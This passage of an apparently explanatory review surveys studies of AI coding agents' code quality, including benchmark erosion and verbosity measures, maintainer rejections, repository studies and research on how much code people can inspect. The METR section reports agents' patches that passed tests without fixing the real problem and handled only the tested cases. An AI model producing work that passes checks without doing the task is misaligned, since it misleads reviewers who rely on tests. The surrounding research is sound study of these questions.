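| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Human programmers | 1 | 1 |

The larger Qwen model wrote many more overlong functions than people did. But the number of overlong functions didn't track model strength very well. With the minimal prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Zhu and colleagues describe as state-of-the-art, wrote fewer than the smaller Qwen model, and the difference between the two Qwen models is small enough to be chance. With the same prompt, the tool also found three functions with too many branches, one each by the larger Qwen model, Gemini and a human programmer, so there was no sign that the models' code was more branched.

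The counts also include programs that didn't work. On problems too hard for all the models, the larger ones tended to fail with long functions full of logic for special cases, while smaller ones such as Llama failed with short, inadequate programs. This difference is weak evidence about whether stronger models pad their working programs. The detailed prompt also told the models to put the core logic inside one function, which makes long functions more likely.

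In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues used MetaGPT, a system in which several agents build an application together. They had it build five applications, each from requirements at four levels of detail. The number of architectural problems rose with the lines of code, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Zhu and colleagues call this a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law", but they counted total problems, not problems per line. Longer programs have more problems even when the rate per line stays the same, so the correlation could be this strong even if quality didn't decline. The experiment also used only one model and no human projects, so it can't show that stronger models do worse, or that agents do worse than people.

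Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) provide a much better test of the link between a model's strength and the length of its code in *Beyond Functional Correctness*. They analyzed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The more accurate models generally wrote longer programs with higher cyclomatic complexity. This is partly because failed programs are often incomplete and therefore short, but the models still differed in length and complexity among correct programs.

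Even among correct programs, it is hard to tell whether a model's code is longer because the model pads it or because a stronger model solves harder problems, which may need longer programs. On hard problems, correct programs averaged 27 lines for Claude Opus 4 and 47 for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, not counting comments and blank lines. But each average covers only the problems that the model solved, so a fair test would compare models on the problems that all of them solved. On easy problems, where differences in which problems each model solved matter less, the ten models that Huang and colleagues profile in detail all averaged between 10 and 13 lines.

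The link between accuracy and length was also weaker when Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 29 of the models on HumanEval, an older set of short exercises. So more accurate models seem to write longer code on contest problems, but there is little evidence that the extra length is bloat. The study didn't include human solutions, so it can't show whether any model writes longer code than a person would.

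These results also depend heavily on the measure. On easy problems, correct programs averaged 34.5 lines for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.8 for Claude Opus 4. Without comments and blank lines, the averages were 12.6 and 9.9, so Gemini's programs went from more than twice as long to a little over a quarter longer. Counts of flagged problems also depend on whether they are adjusted for program length. For one Qwen model, Pylint flagged 5.2 issues per correct program on easy problems and 13.9 on hard ones, but the number of issues per 100 lines of code fell from 46 to 34.

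The Maintainability Index can also be misleading. On hard problems, correct programs by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were similar in length (42 and 39 lines of code) and fairly similar in cyclomatic complexity, but DeepSeek's had an average index of 41 and Gemini's 67. Gemini's programs had about 17 lines of comments each and DeepSeek's had almost none, which suggests that this tool's version of the index, unlike Microsoft's, gives commented code a higher score.

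Neither study removed redundant code from the programs, as Banzhaf and Bakurov did with evolved ones, so neither shows how much of the extra length is bloat.

### What maintainers reject

Experienced programmers can notice problems that tests and formulas miss. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 generated contributions. METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions.

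The Decoder reports that agents often failed to fix the underlying problem even though their code passed the tests, so many of these rejections were not about style. This also weakens the comparisons of programs that pass the same tests, because those programs may behave differently. A generated patch may be shorter than the human one because it handles only the cases that the tests cover.

The rejection rate probably overstates how much of this work would be wasted in practice. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their code, whereas a human contributor would normally respond to the reviewer's comments. METR doesn't claim the result reflects a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

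Differences are smaller in real pull requests. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared agents' and people's pull requests meant to make software run faster. Projects merged 57% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the human ones. The two groups didn't differ significantly in lines of code, average cyclomatic complexity or number of functions. About 40% of the agents' pull requests raised the average complexity of the code, compared with 42% of the human ones.

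However, the agents' pull requests included more extreme cases, and their increases in complexity could be larger. A reviewer may have more trouble with a few very complex changes than with a slight rise in the average, so comparing typical pull requests can miss part of the problem.

A merge doesn't always mean that someone inspected the code. The median time to merge was about two minutes for agents' pull requests and more than two and a half hours for humans'. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, many of the merged changes introduced new Pylint issues, though they often removed old ones too.

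Rejections are just as hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examines pull requests that open-source maintainers had marked as "AI slop", a dismissive term for poor AI-generated work. The maintainers' reasons included failed builds, incorrect fixes, a lack of evidence of testing, and violations of the project's rules. Some maintainers objected to generated code on principle, and others said only that the code looked generated. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests without comment or review, so we can't tell from these records how often the code was too complex to inspect.

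## Does code get worse as agents keep adding to it?

Generated code that starts out no longer than human code could still get worse as agents add to it. Each change might leave a repeated block or an extra branch, and the next agent builds on the result.

### A benchmark of repeated changes

Gabriel Orlanski and colleagues built *SlopCodeBench* to measure this kind of decline. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and must extend its own code. It doesn't see its earlier conversation, so the code is its only record of past decisions.

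In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. The tool then has to support JavaScript and C++, find patterns by the structure of the code, apply fixes automatically and finally handle three more languages. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone will have a lot to rewrite. The specifications describe only how the program behaves from the outside, and the tests are hidden from the agent, so it gets no hints about a good internal design.

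The main experiment covered 15 models. The prompt told them to implement the specification and added "That is all you need to do", without asking for tidy code. No model passed every test for any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. Most of the code in the quality measurements therefore comes from programs with at least one fault.

The benchmark has two measures of quality. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already highly complex. It gives each function a mass that combines branching and length:

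mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

structural erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions, with complexities of 12, 4 and 5 and lengths of 100, 25 and 16 lines. Their masses are 120, 20 and 20. Only the first has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 120/160 = 0.75. If the agent puts the next feature in a new function with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, erosion falls to 120/180 = 0.67. If it puts the feature in the first function instead, adding four decision points and 16 lines, erosion rises to 0.81. A program can therefore grow without eroding, depending on where the new code goes.

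Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. If a 200-line program has 50 duplicate lines and 30 lines that match a pattern, and 10 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10)/200 = 0.35.

Structural erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs through a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. On average, the number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of each program's worst function rose from 27.5 to 69. Most of the added redundancy was copied code, as duplication grew by 96% while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

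The worst functions could become very hard to follow. In a command-line tool for managing resources, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read the user's options, but the last used custom code with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. Complexity rose at every checkpoint, so a reviewer looking at one change at a time could have found each addition reasonable and still ended up with this function.

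### Is the human comparison fair?

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues took the same measurements in 473 maintained Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each. The human means below come from each repository's most recent sampled commit, and the agent means come from all checkpoints.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean structural erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
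| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% (103 of 196) |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% (256 of 378) |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

On average, agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as code in human repositories. But verbosity also rose in most human repositories, only slightly less often than in the agents' programs. The two groups differed more in how often erosion rose, since human repositories were almost as likely to become less eroded as more eroded.

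The rates per step are hard to compare. Each checkpoint adds a whole feature to a program that is only a few features old. Even late in a problem, agents changed lines equal to about 30% of the program at each checkpoint, and few commits to a mature project change that much. On the other hand, two sampled commits from a human project can be years apart. The agents' rate also can't last, because erosion would rise from its mean of 0.68 to its maximum of 1 in 12 more checkpoints. The figures therefore don't establish that agents would erode a mature codebase five times as fast as people do.

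Small programs can also get extreme scores. If the largest function in the earlier example had a complexity of 10, the program's erosion would be zero. One more condition would take the function over the limit and raise erosion to 0.73. In a repository with thousands of functions, the same change would hardly change the score. The human data partly weaken this objection, because projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged 0.33 and those with at least 10,000 averaged 0.37. However, stars measure popularity, and an unpopular project can still be large and old.

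The verbosity measure may be biased against agents because the wasteful patterns it counts were partly found in agents' code. It can also penalize deliberate design choices. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' mean, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of AI models. Maintained repositories are also a favorable sample of human work, since projects that became unworkable may have been abandoned.

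There is strong evidence that agents' own programs erode as the agents keep extending them. They probably also erode faster than comparable human programs, but how much faster is very uncertain. The best test would be to have people solve the same problems one checkpoint at a time, which the study didn't do.

### Does the decline make later changes harder?

If erosion made a program harder to extend, agents should do worse at the next checkpoint after erosion rises. In *SlopCodeBench*, the correlation between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate was only −0.018. The program's length predicted the pass rate better, with a correlation of −0.212, and was also the best predictor of the next checkpoint's cost, at 0.502. The correlations with length could arise because later checkpoints have longer code and harder requirements.

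Agents did perform worse as a problem went on. The share of checkpoints at which they passed the tests of core features fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. *Agentic Software* (2026) summarizes a similar result from EvoClaw, a benchmark on which the success of 12 models fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to at most 38% when agents had to keep developing the same software. In both cases, an early mistake can cause later failures even if the code is simple.

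*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) better isolates the effect of the starting code by comparing how well agents complete a follow-up task when they build on an agent's earlier change or a human's. Across four benchmarks and four leading models, building on agent code lowered the success rate more often than building on human code, though the effect varied with the model and the kind of task. Standard measures of maintainability explained little of the difference. The clearest warning sign was that the agents' code behaved slightly differently from the human code.

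An agent's code can differ from the developers' and cause later failures without being worse, as a case in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) shows. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The project's developers had solved this by defining a module-wide alias, and code they added later relied on it. The agent's version had no such alias. When the researchers combined it with the developers' later code and gave an agent an unrelated task, eight of ten tests failed because of undefined names. That later code didn't exist when the agent made its change, and a human who had chosen another solution could have had the same problem.

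In another case from the same study, the agent was at fault. It added a helper function to a library for reading diffs but failed to meet a requirement. It couldn't see the tests for that requirement, and the next agent built on the faulty code.

These studies suggest that agents' code makes later work harder mainly through inherited faults and mismatched assumptions, and less through tangled structure. A reviewer who looks only for overlong functions would miss both the faults and the assumptions. But agents did the follow-up work in all of these experiments, and people may have more trouble with a 240-line function than an agent that can reread the whole file in seconds.

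### Better instructions

Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether asking for better code would help. In an "anti-slop" prompt, they told agents to avoid giant functions, heavy nesting, long chains of conditions and unnecessary checks. In a "plan-first" prompt, they told agents to plan before coding, write a simple solution and then clean it up. The last column gives the share of checkpoints at which the agent passed all the tests.

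| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

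The anti-slop prompt brought GPT 5.5's erosion well below the human mean of 0.34 and its verbosity close to the human mean of 0.19. Much of the gap between agents and people in the main experiment may therefore have arisen because the prompt asked only for a working program.

However, the prompts mostly didn't stop the decline. Only GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended its problems with better code than it started with. Otherwise, quality kept falling, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Still, at that rate, a better starting point makes a large difference. The prompt lowered GPT 5.5's average erosion by 28 points, and a steady rise of 1.3 points per checkpoint would take more than 20 checkpoints to cancel that out, while the longest problem has only eight.

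The cleaner code was correct somewhat less often. GPT 5.5 passed all the tests at 29 checkpoints with the basic prompt and at 18 with the anti-slop prompt. Some of this drop could be chance, since each model had only one run per prompt, but the number of fully correct results didn't increase in any of the six comparisons. The prompts also raised costs by 12.1% on average. The anti-slop prompt names several of the patterns that the benchmark counts, so the scores may have improved more than the code's readability did.

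### Newer models

In the original experiment, structural erosion fell with each new GPT version from 5.2 Codex to 5.5, but rose slightly from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, had results for newer models on its *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard by November 2026. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons while it works.

| Model | Effort | Erosion | Verbosity |
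|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | High | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.5 | High | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Extra high | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Extra high | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 |
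| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Both trends in erosion reversed. Erosion rose again in the GPT models after 5.5, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 scored much lower than Opus 4.7 at extra-high effort. Redundancy has improved more clearly. GPT 6 Astra's verbosity at extra-high effort was below the human mean, although the complexity in its code was still concentrated in large functions.

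Effort matters about as much as the choice of model. Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at extra high, but the cost per checkpoint rose from about $1 to more than $4. So a team that lowers effort to save money may get code that is harder to maintain.

Newer models have improved less at passing every test. GPT 6 Astra did so at 16.3% of checkpoints, compared with 14.8% for GPT 5.5. The leaderboard gives only averages over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

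### When the task is to tidy up

Repeated changes don't always make code steadily worse. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, gave GPT-5.1 230 short Java files and asked it five times to make the code more readable. Each new request started from the previous result but did not include the earlier conversation. The model left 45% of lines unchanged in the first round, 76% in the second and 92% in the fifth. The code was stabilizing, much as models editing small grid programs kept returning to structures they had already written.

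The average file grew from 58 lines of code to 73, and the number of methods (Java's functions) roughly doubled from 3.1. The growth mostly leveled off after three rounds. It came from splitting code into shorter methods, which many reviewers would welcome, though it is bloat by a strict definition because the model wasn't supposed to change what the code did. In *SlopCodeBench*, by contrast, agents kept adding branches to functions that were already large.

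Peitek and colleagues interpret the convergence as a sign that the model has an internal representation of the most readable version. They tested this by starting from altered copies of each file, with either meaningless names or no comments. All the copies ended up with similar numbers of lines and methods, but the similarity score between the original and the copy without comments fell from 0.98 to about 0.87. The model seems to settle on a style, but it can produce different versions of a file in that style.

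The instructions again affected the outcome. When the prompt emphasized naming, the code's length and number of methods stayed fairly stable, but the model kept renaming things even in later rounds. Refactoring occasionally broke the program, and this could happen in any round, so each extra round adds a small risk.

The two experiments suggest that the decline in agents' code depends heavily on the work people give them. An agent that is only asked for new features has little reason to reorganize existing code. If some requests were for cleanup, the code might stay in better shape. Neither experiment alternated between feature and cleanup requests, which would be closer to how teams maintain software.

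### Projects that adopted an agent

In real projects, people and agents change the same code, and people can repair problems that agents introduce. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in each project's history. It compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that did not adopt Cursor during the study.

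The study's method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change that would probably have happened without Cursor. Suppose total complexity rises from 1,000 to 1,700 in a typical project that adopts Cursor, and from 1,000 to 1,200 in similar projects that don't. The estimated effect of Cursor is only the increase from 1,200 to 1,700, or about 42%.

The actual estimated increase in complexity was close to this, at 41.6%. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30.3%. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. The increases in complexity and warnings lasted through the six months that the researchers followed.

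The 41.6% increase is in the total complexity of the codebase, which normally grows as code is added. In a second analysis that accounts for codebase size, adopting Cursor raised complexity by only about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings. Most of the 41.6% therefore comes from having more code. He and colleagues conclude from the 9% increase that the code written with Cursor was inherently more complex than human code. That is a reasonable reading, but the study didn't measure what the added code does, so more demanding features could explain part of the increase.

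An increase in complexity can also last without continuing to grow. If a project adds a large amount of code in the first two months and never removes it, its complexity will stay high even if people and agents don't write any worse after that. The results fit that pattern at least as well as they fit a steady drift.

The method assumes that adopters would have developed like the comparison projects without Cursor. The two groups followed similar paths before adoption, which supports the assumption. But a team may adopt Cursor just as it begins a big expansion, in which case it would have written the extra code anyway. Configuration files show only that someone tried the tool. The effects were stronger in projects where the people who edited those files wrote at least 80% of the commits, which suggests that Cursor caused some of the change. Half the adopters had three contributors or fewer,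 so the results may not apply to companies with dedicated reviewers.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used a similar method to study agents that open pull requests themselves. Cognitive complexity rose by about 39% and warnings by about 18%, and both increases persisted. Projects sped up substantially only if the agent was their first visible AI tool.

Complexity seems to rise less when teams write down rules for their agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) looked at projects whose first AI tool was an agent. Cognitive complexity rose by 27% in projects that had saved instructions for AI tools in the codebase and by 53% in those that hadn't. This fits the prompt experiment, in which instructions reduced the problem without removing it. But teams that write such rules are probably more careful in general, and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis to test.

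### Do the problems stay in the code?

A burst of poor code can turn into lasting decline if people and agents don't later clean up enough of it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked this cleanup for 302,579 commits by five AI coding tools across 6,299 public repositories. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit, then looked for the same problems in the latest version of the repository.

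The commits introduced 484,366 problems, of which 89.3% were code smells such as unused variables. All of them came from about 9% of the commits. The latest versions of the code still contained 22.7% of the trackable problems. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months, which suggests that most problems disappear fairly soon and the rest tend to stay. However, the tools and projects changed over the period, so the older problems may have differed from the newer ones from the start.

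By the checkers' count, the same commits also fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a small net improvement. They did worse on faults that need more understanding of the program, introducing about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

The number of surviving problems passed 100,000 by February 2026, or about one for every three commits. The number of AI commits was also rising quickly, so the total would grow even if each commit were as good as the last, though Liu and colleagues present it as growing debt. They had no human baseline because they couldn't reliably identify commits made without AI, and earlier studies found that smells in human code often remain for a long time too. The survival rate is also approximate. The automatic method classified about 85% of 99 manually checked cases correctly, and it counts a problem as resolved if someone deletes the whole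 file.

Figures from GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis tools, suggest that developers are doing less upkeep. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports on a study by GitClear and the software company GitKraken of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplication rose 81% from its level before AI tools. Moved code, a sign that developers are reorganizing code for reuse, fell 70%. Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year fell 74%. Code that suppresses errors without dealing with their causes became 47% more common.

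These trends have no comparison group, and AI-assisted commits made up only a quarter of the total, so other changes in the industry could have contributed. GitClear also has a commercial interest in people worrying about code quality, though its chief executive told LeadDev that duplication was no longer rising as fast.

The rise in duplication looks much smaller in studies of whole codebases. In 321 repositories from *SlopCodeBench*'s human sample, the median change in verbosity after January 2024 was an increase of 0.002. Among Cursor adopters, He and colleagues found no significant increase in duplication. The results may differ because the studies count different things. GitClear counts repeats of five or more lines in new changes, while the tool that He and colleagues used usually requires at least ten repeated statements and gives duplicates as a share of the entire codebase. Many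 short copies in recent changes would raise GitClear's figure sharply but barely affect the share in a large, old project.

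## How much code, and how complex, can a person inspect?

Longer and more tangled code is a problem for review only if people can't read and understand it in the time they have. Programmers often advise each other to review no more than a few hundred lines at a sitting. That advice is close to figures IBM published in the 1970s, but there is little evidence for any exact limit.

### How firm is the limit of a few hundred lines?

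*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a method that IBM used to check code before testing it. About four people study the code separately and then meet. One of them talks the others through the logic, covering every branch at least once, while the group looks for errors. They write the errors down but don't discuss fixes. If the fixes change more than 5% of the material, the group inspects all of it again.

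Fagan gave rates for operating-system code of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 lines an hour for the meeting. Teams tended to find fewer errors after about two hours and recovered after doing something else, so Fagan advised two-hour sessions, with at most two a day. Each session would cover 300 lines. At these rates, a team of four would need about 59 person-hours to inspect 1,000 lines, including preparation but not time to fix errors.

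Fagan meant these rates as conservative starting points for scheduling, which teams would replace with their own records. He didn't test how speed affected the number of errors people missed, and he gave no measurements for the two-hour limit. The same paper describes much faster work at the insurer Aetna, where programmers inspected a business program of 4,439 statements, preparing at 709 statements an hour and inspecting at 539. A two-hour session at that speed covers more than 1,000 statements. Inspections of the design and the code together found 82% of the errors that came to light by the end of the program's first six months of use. This was one program, and the percentage excludes errors nobody had noticed by then. Still, if people can inspect simpler code about four times as fast with results this good, 300 lines isn't a fixed limit of human ability.

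Industrial practice stayed near that size, though. Porter and colleagues observed that a typical release of a Lucent telephone switch had about half a million new or changed lines and could need roughly 1,500 inspections, or about 330 lines each. Every inspection involved four or more people, and so many meetings could delay the release. These figures only reflect what Lucent chose to do, so we can't tell from them what would have happened with 1,000 lines per meeting.

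It's hard to tell from ordinary review records whether reading code slowly helps reviewers find more faults. Reviewers may slow down when code looks bad, and bad code has more faults to find. Reviewers would then find more faults per line in slow reviews even if slowness itself made no difference. A fair test would assign the same code to people reading at different speeds.

Fagan's rates are still useful for rough estimates, though Python in 2026 isn't much like the code that his teams read. At the slower rates, one person would take about 20 minutes to prepare and inspect the median change at Google, which was 24 lines. The median reviewer there had roughly 40 minutes per change. The function that Claude Opus 4.7 kept extending in *SlopCodeBench* grew from 38 lines to 240. Depending on whether the Aetna or the operating-system rates apply, the first version would take between 7 and 33 minutes,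 and the last between 47 minutes and three and a half hours. These estimates suggest that an ordinary reviewer would have had enough time to inspect the first version but not the last.

### Do complexity measures predict understanding?

Reading speed depends so much on the code that a score identifying the hard parts would help reviewers plan their time. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) tested 121 candidate measures, including length, cyclomatic complexity and several readability scores. They gave each of 63 participants, 13 of them professional developers and the rest students, up to eight Java methods from a set of 50. Participants could search the web and look up the other code that a method used. Once they said they understood a method, they could no longer see it and had to answer three questions about it, such as what a call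 to another method did.

None of the 121 measures predicted understanding well. The strongest correlation was about 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Scalabrino and colleagues dropped near-duplicates, which left 73 measures, and 51 of those didn't correlate with any of the results, including reading time, correct answers and whether people thought they understood. In one of the strongest correlations, people unexpectedly answered fewer questions correctly about code whose wording was more coherent. Statistical models that combined the measures did better, but not well enough for practical use.

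Understanding code also depends on knowledge that isn't in the code. Scalabrino and colleagues describe four short lines that fetch a browser cookie and attach it to a web request. The names are clear and there are no branches, so the code would score well on any readability metric. But a reader who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might fail or return nothing.

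People were also poor judges of their own understanding. About a fifth of the time, they said they understood a method but got at least two of the three questions wrong. Two readers wrongly thought they understood even the method that took longest, at around six and a half minutes. So a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it in good faith without having understood it.

Cognitive complexity, the score that penalizes nested branches, was not among the 121. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) tested it on data from ten earlier experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. If the score works, people should take longer over high-scoring code, answer fewer questions about it correctly and rate it as less understandable. The first correlation in the table should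 then be positive and the other two negative.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Rated ease of understanding | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |

The correlation with time looks much stronger than any Scalabrino and colleagues found, but differences in statistical method may explain much of the gap. Muñoz Barón and colleagues converted their results to a more common type of correlation, on which 0.16 would be about 0.25. They also averaged the results for each piece of code across its readers, whereas Scalabrino and colleagues appear to have used each reader's result separately.

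Averaging reading times over several people makes them much easier to predict from the code. Suppose that a fifth of the variation in reading times comes from the code and the rest from the readers and chance. A score that captured the code's difficulty perfectly would correlate at only 0.45 with individual reading times, but at 0.83 with averages over nine readers. A manager who wants to know which files will take longest on average can rely on the higher figure, while the lower one is closer to the case of a single reviewer looking at a single change.

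Readers seem to differ widely in how well they understand the same code. In Scalabrino and colleagues' data, correct answers varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* studied a more varied group of developers than the original study, and the differences between them appeared to matter much more than the differences in the code.

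The weak link between complexity and correct answers is the most important result for inspection. Complex code may not cause many more misunderstandings, or, as Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest, people may compensate by taking longer. A reviewer with 40 minutes can't always do that, so under a deadline the extra difficulty could lead to missed faults. The experiments the researchers combined weren't designed to test this.

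The code in these experiments was also simpler than the most complex code that agents write. In nine of the ten experiments, no piece of code had a cognitive complexity above 16, and in the tenth the maximum was 46. The 240-line function in *SlopCodeBench* had a cyclomatic complexity of 92. Cognitive and cyclomatic complexity scores aren't interchangeable, but functions like that one are probably well outside the range that researchers have tested on people.

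Complexity scores often disagree even with programmers' impressions of the code. *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics* (Hao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 27 programmers read code. Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity scores both differed considerably from how complex the programmers thought the code was, and often did not rise steadily as perceived complexity rose.

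### Why length explains so much

Longer code usually has more branches, names and symbols, so most complexity measures rise with length. If long functions have more bugs, any of these measures will seem to predict bugs. Researchers have to account for length to show that a measure tells them more than length alone does.

Many measures fail that test. It Will Never Work in Theory's *the confounding effect of class size on the validity of object oriented metrics* (2011) summarizes a study by El Emam and colleagues of measures that were supposed to predict which parts of a program have bugs. Once the researchers accounted for the number of lines, none of the measures predicted bugs any longer. A larger study of open-source software reached the same conclusion.

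*Revisiting the Debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an earlier experiment in which developers read code faster when it followed certain rules, such as limiting nesting. But the code that broke the rules was also longer, so developers may have taken more time simply because there was more to read. Length could also partly explain the 0.54 correlation between cognitive complexity and time.

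Dividing a score by the number of lines creates a new bias. A three-line method with no branches has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, or 33 per 100 lines. A 60-line method with nine decisions has a complexity of 10, or 17 per 100 lines, so the trivial method looks twice as complex. Chowdhury and colleagues studied about 730,000 Java methods from 47 projects and found biases of this general kind in all the measures they checked.

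In a better test, they then used a method's length alone to predict how often developers would revise it, added one other measure, and checked whether the prediction improved. Each of the seven measures helped. A readability score, for example, improved the fit by at least 10% in more than 80% of the projects. These are relative gains, so if length explained 10% of the variation, a 10% improvement would raise that to only 11%. Developers also revise code for many reasons besides finding it confusing. Still, the result is good evidence that the measures contain some information beyond length.

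Nesting depth was less informative for long methods because their depths fall within a narrow range, while cyclomatic complexity can keep rising as methods get longer. Cyclomatic complexity is therefore probably the better warning sign for the very long functions that agents sometimes build up.

Researchers have to control for code length to find out whether branching matters in itself, but reviewers still have to read the extra lines. When projects adopted Cursor, most of the rise in total complexity came from having more code, and that code takes time to inspect even if each function is as simple as before.

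### Attention and working memory

Brain scans suggest that length and complexity may strain readers in different ways. In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, Peitek and colleagues (2021) had 19 people read short pieces of code in a scanner and compared the results with more than 41 measures of the code. The measures explained mental effort only to a limited degree. Longer code demanded more attention, while code with more distinct names and symbols put more load on working memory.

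If this is right, repetitive code mainly takes more attention to read. The padded version of the ticket-price function is more than three times as long as the plain one but adds only one variable, so the reader has more to get through but little more to remember. The copied code that agents accumulated in *SlopCodeBench* may have a similar effect. However, a reader who recognizes a copied block may also skim past the one line that differs.

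The evidence from brain scans is still weak. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that an earlier study of 16 students found that, of the measures it tested, code length had the weakest link with concentration, and that the students concentrated less on code with higher cyclomatic complexity. The samples are too small and the code too short for either study to show how many lines or names a reviewer can manage.

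### Working with AI-assisted code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (*Echoes of AI*, 2025) tested whether AI assistance makes code harder for the next developer to extend. In late 2024 they had developers add a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with an AI assistant. They then randomly assigned the resulting code to new developers, who extended it without AI. Of the 151 people who completed the experiment, 95% were professional developers.

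The 75 people in the second stage took a median of 136 minutes when they received AI-assisted code and 173 minutes when they didn't. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and the data are compatible with work on AI-assisted code being anywhere from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The extended code didn't differ significantly in CodeHealth either, a quality score that falls when a file contains code smells. CodeHealth comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

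This is decent evidence that AI assistance didn't do great harm, but it can't rule out moderate harm. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second stage. With 75, they would miss a medium-sized effect about 43% of the time and a small one 83% of the time. They also counted only people who finished with working code, a third of those assigned to the second stage. Some of the rest may never have started, but if others gave up because the code was so bad, the completion times wouldn't show it.

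Four people in the AI-assisted group added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody in the other group added more than 660. The largest addition had 10,788 lines, roughly 90% of them comments, tests and a library for styling web pages. It had the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first stage, so a high score doesn't rule out a very large addition. Someone then extended this code successfully.

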